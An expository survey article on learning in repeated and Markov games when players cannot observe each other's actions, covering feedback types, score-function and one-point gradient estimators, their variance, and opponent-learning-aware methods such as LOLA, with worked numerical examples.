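# Learning in games when players cannot see one another's actions: gradient estimates and convergence

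## What does a player know when it cannot see the others' actions?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what all the participants do. The theory of learning in games studies what happens when the same players meet many times and each changes its behaviour in response to its experience. When the players are programs that learn from rewards, the subject is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its applications include poker, robotics and automated trading.

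Many learning rules assume that each player can see the others' actions. In fictitious play, a classic rule, a player counts how often its opponent has chosen each action and responds to those counts. But players often cannot see their opponents' actions. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) describes firms in a new market, each of which sees only the market price and its own past output. A firm may not know how many rivals it has, or that it has any, and it attributes the effects of their actions to market noise. Such a firm can still learn, but how much depends on the game and on exactly what the firm observes after each move.

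### From a matrix to a hidden state

The simplest setting is a two-player matrix game, played repeatedly. In each round, one player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and the matrix entry at that position gives the expected payoff. In a zero-sum game, the row player loses what the column player wins, so one number gives both players' payoffs. Either player may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities over that player's own actions. If the row player uses probabilities x and the column player uses y, the row player's expected loss is xᵀAy, the average of the entries of the matrix A weighted by their probabilities.

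*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) constructs a family of games, and two small games from it will serve as a running example. They differ only in the top row.

| Row player's chance of losing the round | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Game G, top row | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Game H, top row | 9/12 | 3/12 |
| Both games, bottom row | 4/12 | 8/12 |

Against an opponent who exploits every weakness, the row player should choose the top row two-thirds of the time in G and two-fifths of the time in H. The column player should choose each column equally often in both games.

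A Markov game adds states, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies the zero-sum version. Both players observe the current state s and choose actions a and b. They receive a reward R(s, a, b), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). The game has some chance of stopping at each step. Other papers instead fix the number of steps, or let the game run forever and multiply rewards by a discount factor γ below 1 at each step, so that later rewards count for less.

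A player's policy gives the probability of picking each of its actions in every state. The player's return is the sum of its rewards in one episode, which is a single run through the game. The player's value, Vᵢ(π), is its expected return when everybody follows the joint policy π. This value depends on all the policies, including those the player cannot see.

In a partially observable Markov game, the state is hidden. Each player receives a private, possibly noisy observation at each step, as a poker player sees only its own cards and a robot only what its camera shows. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) sets out the general model. A policy maps the player's whole history of observations and actions to its next action, because an old observation may still bear on the present state. Policies can therefore be very large,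 since even with two actions and two possible observations, a player at step ten could have any of 524,288 histories. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses finite-window policies, which depend only on recent history. A window of three observations and the two actions between them has 32 possible cases. Even with a short window, players may hold inconsistent beliefs about the state because each has seen different things.

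### What reaches the player after each move

In the most informative setting, each player learns every other player's policy. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, describes two players who each choose a strategy and then learn the strategy the other chose. A row player who knows its own loss matrix A and sees the column player's strategy y can compute Ay, the expected loss of each row, and hence its best reply. In a zero-sum game it also knows the other player's payoffs, which are the negatives of its own. In other games it sees the others' strategies but has to guess at the payoffs behind them.

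With gradient feedback, a player does not see y but still receives the whole vector Ay, which gives the expected payoff of every action it could have taken. This vector is the gradient of xᵀAy with respect to x, the rate at which the loss changes as the player shifts probability onto each row. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) analyses dynamics with this feedback. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) defines the counterpart for Markov games, "full feedback", in which a player receives the exact expected future cost of each of its own actions in every state after each episode. The player can improve its policy without estimation error, but it cannot reconstruct the game. For example, if the column player mixes evenly, the vector is (1/2, 1/2) in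 both G and H.

With another kind of feedback, a player sees the others' sampled actions along with its own payoff. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, give examples such as companies that can see their competitors' prices and a defender who may see which targets an attacker probed. A row player with this feedback can average its payoffs separately for each cell of the matrix. As Fiegel and colleagues observe, it can estimate the entire matrix if every action is played often enough. If both players mix evenly for 400 rounds, each cell comes up about 100 times, and the estimate of the top-left entry is typically off by about 0.05. The two candidate values for that entry, 7/12 and 9/12, are 0.17 apart, so the player can tell G from H with fair confidence.

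A player that cannot see the opponent's action gets only bandit feedback, which is the payoff of its own action each round. (The name comes from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit".) The same 400 rounds then cannot help it tell G from H. Against an even mix, each row loses half the time in both games, so even four million rounds would not help. If the column player favored one column, the records from the two games would differ, but a player that knows neither the matrix nor the column player's mix could not tell which one explains its payoffs.

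Own-trajectory feedback extends this to games with states. After each episode, a player knows the states or observations it saw, the actions it took and the rewards it received. It can average the rewards and count the states that followed each of its actions in each state, and it can estimate its own gradient, though not exactly. It cannot tell how much each of the other players contributed to those averages. Liu and colleagues consider an intermediate arrangement in which a player may watch a replay of the finished episode from the others' viewpoints, and Chu and colleagues consider one in which somebody publishes the total output of the firms in a market.

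### The others as part of the environment

A player that updates its policy from its own record alone is an independent learner. In its calculations the others are part of the scenery, and there is a condition under which this is exactly right. Suppose the others hold their policies π₋ᵢ fixed, and that those policies depend only on the current state. Then player i can average over what the others might do:

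r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The averaged rewards and transitions define an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single learner in a fixed environment. Yorulmaz and colleagues call it the player's induced MDP. As long as the others keep their policies fixed, its values exactly equal the player's values in the game.

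Jordan and Kamgarpour run experiments on devices that transmit over a shared radio channel. In a toy version with two devices, a device earns 1 if it transmits alone, loses 1 if both transmit, and gets 0 if it stays silent. If the other device transmits 30% of the time, transmitting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and the device can learn that figure without detecting the other. If the other device is also learning and starts to transmit 60% of the time, the average falls to −0.2. A device that pools 100 old trials with 100 new ones will estimate +0.1 and keep transmitting at a loss.

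The same averaging can give a player a wrong model of its environment. In the model of Chu and colleagues, the next price is s·p + (1 − s)(a − b·Q) plus noise, where p is the current price, Q is the total output of all firms, and s measures how sluggishly the price moves. Suppose s = 0.5, a = 10 and b = 1, and a single rival produces 0.2p + 1. Substituting the rival's rule gives a next price of 0.4p + 4.5 − 0.5q plus noise, where q is the firm's own output. A firm that believes it is alone will fit this equation with s = 0.4, a = 7.5 and b ≈ 0.83. All three values are wrong for the market itself, and more of the firm's own data will not correct them. They are still the right values for choosing q, because they already include the rival's behaviour. If the rival changes its rule to 0.4p + 1, the firm's estimate of s falls to 0.3, although the market has not changed.

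Daskalakis and colleagues describe the general problem as distribution shift. When players update independently, each player's data come from an environment that the others' updates keep changing, which can break the assumptions of single-player algorithms. With hidden states or opponents that remember the past, a player's latest observation may not serve as a state even if the others never update, because what happens next may depend on things the player has not observed.

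### Uncoupled and radically uncoupled rules

Economists classify learning rules by the information they use. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment does not depend on the others' payoff functions. The adjustment may depend on the others' strategies because, as Hart and Mas-Colell remark, what others do is much easier to observe than why they do it. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, call a rule radically uncoupled if it depends on neither the opponent's payoffs nor the opponent's actions.

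Their own rule uses only the player's own actions and payoffs. A person draws actions from a hat full of tickets, and the mix of tickets is a mixed strategy. Now and then the telephone rings, and during the call the person absent-mindedly picks an action at random. At the end of the day, the person compares the average payoff off the phone with the average each action earned during calls. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the person chooses a new hat, with every hat having some chance. Otherwise the person keeps the old one. The calls are needed because a player who cannot see the opponent's moves cannot calculate what a different action would have earned, and so has to try it.

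*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) uses "completely uncoupled" and "payoff-based" as synonyms for "radically uncoupled." *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) writes such a rule as a function of the player's own past actions and payoffs. In Markov games, the player normally also sees the state, which depends partly on the others' actions.

Players who cannot see one another's actions may still be able to communicate. Fiegel and colleagues note that two programs could pass each other messages through their choice of moves, because each player's payoff depends on what the other does. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore also limit each player's memory to a constant number of past trajectories and parameter vectors, to stop the players from coordinating their moves, reconstructing the whole game and solving it privately. Their method still requires the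 players to agree beforehand on which of them learns faster. Yorulmaz and colleagues rule out shared random numbers during learning. Results about "independent" learners may therefore assume different amounts of coordination between players.

### What counts as success

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Each player randomises independently of the others. The set is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε by such a change. The radio game has an equilibrium in which one device always transmits and the other stays silent, and another in which each device transmits at random half the time and earns nothing on average.

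A coarse correlated equilibrium allows the players' choices to depend on a common random draw. For example, suppose a fair coin decides which device transmits in each round. Each device earns 1/2 on average, and a device that decided before the toss to transmit regardless would earn 0. No pair of separately randomising policies can give both devices 1/2. The concept is weaker than Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one. It matters for learning because of its connection to regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned over all episodes by using the best single policy throughout, with the others playing as they did. If every player's regret, divided by the number of episodes, is at most ε, then drawing one past episode at random and having all players replay their policies from it gives an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.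 The players need a shared draw to replay the same episode, even if they learned without one.

For two-player zero-sum games the usual yardstick is the exploitability gap, also known as the duality gap. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply:

gap(x, y) = max over columns j of (xᵀA)ⱼ − min over rows i of (Ay)ᵢ

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Neither player can compute the gap from its own record. Suppose the game is G, the column player mixes evenly, and the row player chooses the top row two times in five, which would be correct for H. Both rows lose half the time, so the row player has nothing to gain by changing and sees no sign of a mistake. But the column player could switch to Right and raise its winning chance from 0.5 to about 0.57, so the gap is 1/15. Foster and Young note that their telephone-answering players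 likewise do not know when their search has reached an equilibrium.

Learning produces a sequence of policy pairs, and researchers mean several things when they say that it converges. Matching pennies, where the row player loses 1 if the two coins match and nothing otherwise, shows how these meanings differ. If the players cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails, the gap is 1 in every round, yet each player's average strategy over a full cycle is an even mix, which is the equilibrium. In average-iterate convergence, the averaged policies approach equilibrium, even if the policies in individual rounds do not.

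Best-iterate convergence requires the smallest gap so far to tend to zero, so players who reach equilibrium once every ten rounds and otherwise cycle satisfy it. Last-iterate convergence requires the gap of the current policies to tend to zero. Cai and colleagues place random-iterate convergence between the two. It requires the average gap over the rounds so far to tend to zero, so a pair that strays from equilibrium only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies it without last-iterate convergence. In games with more players or mixed interests, the same definitions apply, with the gap replaced by the largest gain any single player could make by changing policy alone.

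Which sense of convergence matters depends on the use. Averaging is easy for a table of probabilities, but, as Fiegel and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to average policies stored in neural networks. A best iterate is of little use to players who cannot tell which round produced it. Fiegel and colleagues also distinguish last-iterate convergence from output convergence, where a learner may play one policy while reporting another that it believes to be good, which leaves it freer to experiment. Under last-iterate convergence, a player has to keep the policy it actually plays close to equilibrium while it tries actions to find out what they earn.

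## Can a player estimate its own gradient without seeing the others' actions?

A player can estimate the gradient of its own value from its own states, actions and rewards, as long as the other players keep their policies fixed. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many episodes. Individual estimates can still vary greatly, and much of the research concerns ways to reduce this variance.

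### Why the others' policies drop out

Policy gradient methods describe a player's policy by a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters x. The player repeatedly changes x slightly in the direction that raises its expected return fastest, which is ∇ₓV, the gradient of its value V with respect to x. Calculating this gradient directly requires knowing the rules of the game and the others' policies. The score-function estimator requires neither, as Daskalakis and colleagues prove for two players.

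Take one episode τ, in which the game passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on while the player takes actions aₜ and its opponent takes actions bₜ. The probability of exactly this episode is a product:

Pr(τ) = ρ(s₀) · Πₜ πₓ(aₜ | sₜ) · Πₜ π_y(bₜ | sₜ) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)

Here ρ gives the probabilities of the starting states, πₓ is the player's own policy, and π_y is the opponent's. The player's value is the sum of R(τ)·Pr(τ) over all possible episodes, where R(τ) is its return. For a given episode the return is a fixed number, so only Pr(τ) changes with x. By the chain rule, ∇Pr(τ) = Pr(τ)·∇log Pr(τ), and substituting this turns the gradient into an average over episodes:

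∇ₓV = E[ R(τ) · ∇ₓ log Pr(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state, the transitions and the opponent's policy do not contain x, so their gradients are zero. Only the player's own policy remains:

∇ₓV = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ₓ log πₓ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The player knows everything inside the brackets. In REINFORCE, the standard algorithm of this kind, it plays an episode, adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions it took (the "scores"), and multiplies the sum by its return. Additional players only add factors that drop out in the same way. An opponent's factor also drops out if the opponent acts on its memory of the whole episode, because the factor still does not contain x.

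The opponent does still affect the result, through the return and through the states that come up. The player samples those effects in the right proportions simply by playing. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, use an equivalent formula that makes this explicit. The derivative of player i's value with respect to the probability of action aᵢ in state s is

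d(s) · Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / (1 − γ)

where d(s) measures how often play visits s, with later visits counting for less, and Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the expected return from taking aᵢ there, averaged over what the others might do. The others enter the gradient only through these averages.

The other players' policies must stay fixed while the player gathers its data. If they change between episodes, each episode still gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the policies in use at the time, but an average over many episodes goes out of date. The estimate also leaves out any effect of the player's behaviour on the others' later policies.

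*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) removes the pause between updates, so each player updates its policy after every step. A player's state responds only to its own actions, but its payoff may depend on everyone's states and actions. The player sees its own state, action and payoff. Because policies change while the data arrive, the mix of states a player visits lags behind the mix its current policy would eventually produce. Etesami bounds the resulting error and proves that average regret shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T steps. The constants depend on the size of each player's own state space, not on the much larger number of joint states.

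### What seeing the actions adds

A player can estimate its own gradient without seeing the others' actions. In an appendix to *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) derive an unbiased estimate from only the player's own states, actions and rewards. Their main text says that a player can do without the others' policies as long as it observes the others' actions, but this condition is sufficient, not necessary. The appendix's estimator also improves slightly on the formula above because it multiplies each reward only by the scores of actions taken up to that point. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so the omitted terms average to zero.

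A player can estimate its gradient more precisely if it knows its payoff table and sees the other player's action. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma a player earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if it defects while the other cooperates, and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. Both cooperate with probability 0.5, and the player wants the derivative of its value with respect to its own probability of cooperating. The score is 1/0.5 = 2 when it cooperates and −2 when it defects. With the extra information, the player can instead compare what cooperating and defecting would each have earned against the other's action, which gives 3 − 5 = −2 if the other cooperated and 0 − 1 = −1 if it defected.

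| Outcome (each has probability 1/4) | Payoff | Estimate from own action and payoff | Estimate with known table and visible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | −2 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| Both defect | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Variance | | 32.75 | 0.25 |

Both methods give the true derivative of −1.5 on average, so both push the player towards less cooperation overall. To bring the typical error down to 0.1, the less informed player needs about 3,275 rounds and the better informed one needs 25. The less informed player's estimate also has the wrong sign in one round in four. After mutual cooperation it is +6, which pushes the player towards more cooperation, although defecting would have earned a higher payoff in that round.

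Most of the advantage in this example comes from knowing the table. The four payoffs all differ, so a player with the table could work out the other's action from its own payoff. This would not work in games G and H, where the row player learns only whether it won or lost. A player that sees the actions but does not know the table has to estimate the table first. Mazumdar and colleagues note that with continuous actions, a player that knows its own cost function and observes everybody's actions can calculate its gradient exactly.

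### Rare actions and forced exploration

The estimate gets noisier as a policy gets closer to deterministic. Suppose the player in the dilemma has learned to cooperate only once in a thousand rounds, while the other still cooperates half the time. The true derivative is still −1.5, but nearly every round yields an estimate of about −5 or −1, and these average −3. The remaining +1.5 comes from the one round in 2,000 in which both cooperate, when the estimate is 3/0.001 = 3,000. The estimator remains unbiased, but its variance is about 4,500, and a player that stops after a few hundred rounds will probably see no mutual cooperation and get an average near −3.

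An action with probability p is played in a fraction p of rounds and produces a score of size 1/p each time, so its contribution to the average squared estimate grows as 1/p. Forced exploration limits this growth by setting a minimum for p. In the version Daskalakis and colleagues analyse, the player follows its learned probabilities with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of its A actions uniformly at random, so every action has probability at least ε/A. With ε = 0.1 in the dilemma, each action has probability at least 0.05, and the variance is at most about 262 against an opponent that cooperates half the time.

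For Markov games with rewards between −1 and 1, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the variance is at most

24A² / (ε ζ⁴)

where ζ is the smallest chance that the game stops at any step. The factor A²/ε comes from the floor: each of the A actions contributes at most A/ε. The rest reflects the length of episodes, since a longer episode has both a larger possible return and more scores to add up. Doubling the typical length multiplies the bound by 16. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and episodes of about ten steps, the bound is 9.6 million. That is a worst case, but it shows why long games are hard for this estimator.

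Exploration prevents a player from ever settling on a single action. The estimate is unbiased for the policy the player actually uses, which includes the random moves. If ε = 0.1, a player that should always defect will still cooperate 5% of the time. The exploration rate therefore has to shrink as the target error shrinks, which raises the variance again. In the convergence theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, where one player learns much faster than the other, the slower player's ε is proportional to the target error and the faster player's is proportional to the square of that error.

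When many players explore at once, each disturbs the payoffs that the others are trying to measure. Yardim, Cayci and He (2025), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games*, study this in games where payoffs depend on how many players choose each option, as with commuters who pick a route and learn only their own travel time. Their randomised exploration scheme gives low-variance estimates without coordination. For payoffs between 0 and 1 that satisfy a monotonicity condition, they show that after T rounds with N players, the most a player could still gain by switching is of order N^(3/4)/√T + N^(−1/4). With 1,000 commuters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term stays above 1 for about 32,000 rounds, and until then the bound is uninformative because no player can gain more than 1.

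### One payoff from one perturbed action

Many actions are quantities, such as a price, a bid or an output level. A player can then estimate its gradient by jiggling the action itself. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, set out the one-point estimator for games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own action. The player has a current base action x with d components. It draws a random direction z of length 1, plays x + δz for some small radius δ, receives a payoff u, and forms

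v̂ = (d/δ) · u · z

With a single component, z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average of v̂ is [u(x + δ) − u(x − δ)]/2δ. This is the slope of u between x − δ and x + δ, although the player tries only one of these points in each round.

For example, in a market with two firms, the price is 10 minus total output, production costs nothing, and each firm's base output is 3. A firm's profit is then 3 × 4 = 12, and its true gradient is 10 − 2·3 − 3 = 1, so it should produce a little more. Suppose the rival stays at 3 and the firm uses δ = 1. If the firm produces 4, it earns 12 and its estimate is +12. If it produces 2, it earns 10 and its estimate is −10. These estimates average 1, the true gradient, and their variance is 121. With δ = 0.1, the estimates are +120.9 and −118.9, and the variance is about 14,400.

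A large δ also has a drawback, because it can bias the estimate. The estimator's mean is the gradient of the payoff averaged over nearby actions, which equals the true gradient here only because profit is quadratic. If the firm also had a cost of x³, the mean would be off by δ², which is 1 when δ = 1 and 0.01 when δ = 0.1. Bravo and colleagues prove that in general the bias is at most proportional to δ, while the average squared size of the estimate grows as 1/δ². Near the edge of the allowed range, a firm also has to shift its base action inward so that the perturbed action stays within the range, which adds another bias proportional to δ.

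The rival is usually experimenting too. Mazumdar and colleagues describe a version in which every player publishes its current action and a player's query changes only its own action, while Bravo and colleagues let all players perturb their actions at once. If both firms use δ = 1 and flip separate coins, the first firm's four possible estimates are 8, 16, −8 and −12. Their mean is still 1, and the variance rises only from 121 to 131. The coins must be independent. If both firms used the same coin, they would always move together, and the first firm would see only the estimates 8 and −12, whose mean is −2. It would then cut output when it should raise it, and more data would make it more confident in the wrong direction.

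A single learner usually reduces the variance by querying the same function at two points and subtracting. Bravo and colleagues argue that this fails in a game because the other players may move between the two queries. In the example, a firm that produces 3 + δ in one round and 3 − δ in the next will estimate −2 if the rival made the same moves and 4 if the rival made the opposite ones, however small δ is. But these errors cancel on average if the coins are independent, and they do not grow as δ shrinks. Residual estimation needs only one query per estimate. It subtracts the previous round's payoff from the current one before multiplying by z/δ. The previous payoff is independent of the current coin, so the mean stays at 1, while the variance at δ = 0.1 falls from about 14,400 to about 19. This works as long as base actions move slowly and payoffs have no random noise of their own, since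 the subtraction does not remove that noise and it is still divided by δ.

Later papers use these remedies. *Bandit Online Learning in Merely Coherent Games with Multi-Point Pseudo-Gradient Estimate* (2023) averages over several random perturbations before each update. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) treats games with shared linear constraints and finds an error of roughly t^(−1/4) with one payoff per step and t^(−1/2) with two. The one-point rule is still standard, though. For example, *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026), a paper about coupling between players' exploration, starts from it.

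The estimator's variance slows convergence to equilibrium. The clearest results are for strongly monotone games, such as the two-firm market, in which, roughly, the effect of a player's own action on its gradient outweighs the effect of the others' actions. Bravo and colleagues prove that if all players use the one-point estimator in such a game, the expected squared distance from the unique equilibrium after n rounds is of order n^(−1/3). They shrink δ as n^(−1/3) and the learning step as 1/n, so that the accumulated bias and variance fall at the same rate. With noisy but unbiased gradients, the expected squared distance is of order 1/n. Setting constants aside, reaching a squared distance of 0.01 takes a million rounds with the one-point estimator and a hundred with gradients.

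*Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) improves the rate to about n^(−1/2), which cuts the million rounds to ten thousand. Each player draws its perturbation from an ellipsoid instead of a sphere of fixed radius. The ellipsoid is wide where there is room and narrow near an edge of the allowed range, so it never leaves the range. No method can do better than n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, because that limit already applies to one learner with no opponents. In this class of games, the slowdown from bandit feedback therefore comes entirely from having to estimate a slope from single payoffs, and the presence of other learners does not slow the rate further.

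Less is settled outside this class. For zero-sum games whose payoff is linear in each player's strategy, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives a last-iterate rate of T^(−1/6), and *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves this to about T^(−1/4).

### What a player's own data cannot identify

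These estimators work because the gradient depends on the others only through averages. A player's own data do not identify anything finer than that.

A player that does not know the payoff table cannot learn the payoff for each joint action, just as the row player could not tell game G from game H. In the dilemma, an opponent who cooperates half the time would produce the same record as a slot machine with two levers, one paying 3 or 0 at random and the other 5 or 1. In the notation of Ding and colleagues, the player can estimate Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ), but not the value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) of each combination of actions.

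A player cannot recover the others' policies either, unless it has outside knowledge. If it knows the dilemma's payoff table and averages 1.5 from cooperating, then 3q = 1.5, so the other player cooperates with probability q = 0.5. Against an opponent with ten actions, it would have only two averages from which to work out nine unknown probabilities. More players make this even harder, because a firm that knows the demand curve can deduce its rivals' total output from the price, but not how much each rival produced.

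The others' gradients depend on their own payoffs, which do not appear in the player's record. If the opponent in the dilemma cares only about its own payoff, its gradient with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −1.5. If it wants to maximise the first player's payoff instead, the gradient is +3.5. While the opponent keeps cooperating with probability one half, the first player's data look the same in both cases.

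Seeing the opponent's actions would reveal its policy, but its payoffs would remain uncertain. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) considers an observer of two players who are at an equilibrium of an unknown game. The observer can recover at most the set of all payoff tables for which the observed strategies form an equilibrium. That set always includes the table in which every payoff is zero, since no player can then gain by changing its strategy.

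## Which parts of a gradient depend on what the others did?

The estimator in the previous section measures how a player's return would change if only that player shifted its policy, and the player can compute it from its own record. A player needs more than its own record if it wants to account for its return after the others have reacted, learn from old data, or raise the group's total payoff.

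### The return after everybody has updated

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study a player that chooses its starting policy parameters to maximize its return after all players have updated their policies. The players hold their policies fixed for some number of episodes, then each takes a gradient step to raise its own return, and they play again with the new policies.

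Take a single update, which moves the player's parameters from x₀ to x₁ and the others' from y₀ to y₁. Let τ₀ be an episode played before the update, τ₁ an episode played after it, and G(τ₁) the player's return in the later one. The meta-multiagent policy gradient theorem of Kim and colleagues gives the gradient of the later return as

∇V = E[ G(τ₁) · ( ∇ log π(τ₀ | x₀) + ∇ log π(τ₁ | x₁) + ∇ log π(τ₁ | y₁) ) ]

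Every gradient here is with respect to x₀, and log π(τ | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions that the policy with parameters x took in episode τ. With several updates, the second and third terms each become a sum with one entry per update.

The first term, "current policy", credits the player's actions before the update with the return it earned afterwards. The second, "own learning", accounts for the effect of the player's starting parameters on its own later policy. The third, "peer learning", accounts for their effect on the other players' later policies. The opponent's factor dropped out in the previous section because it did not contain the player's parameters. Here it stays because the others learned from episodes in which the player took part, so y₁ depends on x₀.

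A player can calculate the first two terms from its own record. By the chain rule, the peer-learning term is the rate at which y₁ changes with x₀, multiplied by the score of the others' actions under y₁. To calculate the score, the player needs the others' actions and parameters. To calculate the rate, it also needs to know how the others turn their experience into updates, which depends on their rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore supply the others' parameters during training. Once trained, the player adapts to new opponents using only its own observations and rewards.

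Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) had already derived a gradient with the first two terms in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, for simulated wrestlers facing an opponent that improves between rounds. Their formula has no peer-learning term. Kim and colleagues explain that the original training setup didn't need one, because the opponent improved by practising against copies of itself and the wrestler's actions could not affect it. Without that term, the gradient is wrong when the opponent learns from the episodes the two play together.

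### A game in which the estimate has the wrong sign

A small game shows how large the error can be. Player i chooses a number x and earns xy, while player j chooses a number y and earns −xy. Suppose both start at 1 and each takes one gradient step of size 0.5. Player i's gradient is y = 1, so x rises to 1.5. Player j's gradient is −x = −1, so y falls to 0.5. After the updates, player i earns 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

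Suppose player i had started slightly higher. Its updated number would be higher by the same amount, which would raise its payoff by 0.5 per unit of x, because j's updated number is 0.5. But player j would also have moved down by an extra half unit for every unit of x. Each unit of y then adds 1.5 to player i's payoff, so j's move would lower that payoff by 0.75 per unit of x. The true gradient is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

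| What player i takes into account | Gradient at x = y = 1 |
|---|---|
| Its payoff now, before anybody updates | +1 |
| Its payoff after the updates, ignoring its effect on j | +0.5 |
| Its payoff after the updates, including its effect on j | −0.25 |

A direct check confirms the sign. If player i starts at 1.1, the updated numbers are 1.6 and 0.45, and it earns 0.72 instead of 0.75. (The current-policy term plays no part because nothing in this game is random.)

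Suppose player i keeps adjusting its starting value x against player j, who always starts at y = 1. Without the peer-learning term, player i ignores its influence on player j's update. Its estimated gradient is then 1 − 0.5x, so it raises x until it reaches 2. Player j's update then takes y to zero, and player i's payoff falls from its initial 0.75 to zero. With the full gradient, 0.75 − x, player i settles at x = 0.75 and earns about 0.78.

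Kim and colleagues ran a version of this game with an update step of 0.75 and opponents whose starting numbers were drawn at random between −1 and 1. The player's performance got worse during training without the peer-learning term, but with the term the player converged smoothly to a winning strategy.

A smaller learning rate helps only a player that looks a short way ahead. From x = y = 1, the estimate without the peer-learning term has the right sign for a single step smaller than about 0.41. But if both players take fifty steps of 0.01, the small effects of each step on the other player add up, and the true gradient of player i's final payoff is about −0.30, while the estimate without the term is about +0.40.

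The term matters less when players have the same interests. If both players earned x times y, the true gradient after one step of 0.5 would be 2.25 and the estimate without the term 1.5, so the player would still move in the right direction. When two players shared control of a simulated running robot and received the same reward, Kim and colleagues found that their method did about as well without the term as with it. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that was also learning, the term raised the player's total reward from 6.13 to 13.77. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the player learned to lose slightly at first to win more later.

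### LOLA and the cross-derivative

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method built on this effect, known as LOLA. A LOLA player does not maximise its return against the opponent's present parameters y. It maximises its return against the parameters the opponent will have after one ordinary gradient step of size η. Foerster, Chen and colleagues approximate this return to first order and differentiate it, which gives the update direction

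∇ₓV₁ + η · (∇_yV₁)ᵀ · ∇ₓ∇_yV₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the player and its opponent. The first part is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇_yV₁ measures how much the player gains when the opponent's parameters change, and the cross-derivative ∇ₓ∇_yV₂ measures how the opponent's own gradient shifts when the player's parameters change. The derivation ignores the fact that ∇_yV₁ itself varies with x.

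In the x-times-y game with η = 0.5, the LOLA direction at x = y = 1 is 1 + 0.5 × 1 × (−1) = 0.5, half the ordinary gradient. It differs from −0.25 because LOLA looks ahead only to the opponent's step and keeps the player's own parameters fixed. With a step of 0.1, two players who follow their ordinary gradients move about 0.5% further from the equilibrium at x = y = 0 in every round, while two LOLA players move about 4.5% closer. Foerster, Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in repeated matching pennies, where LOLA players reached the equilibrium of even mixing in 98.8% of cases and ordinary gradient learners in none.

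LOLA's best-known result is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player could base its move on what both had done in the previous round, and the payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is close to constant defection. LOLA players averaged −1.06, and most of them learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

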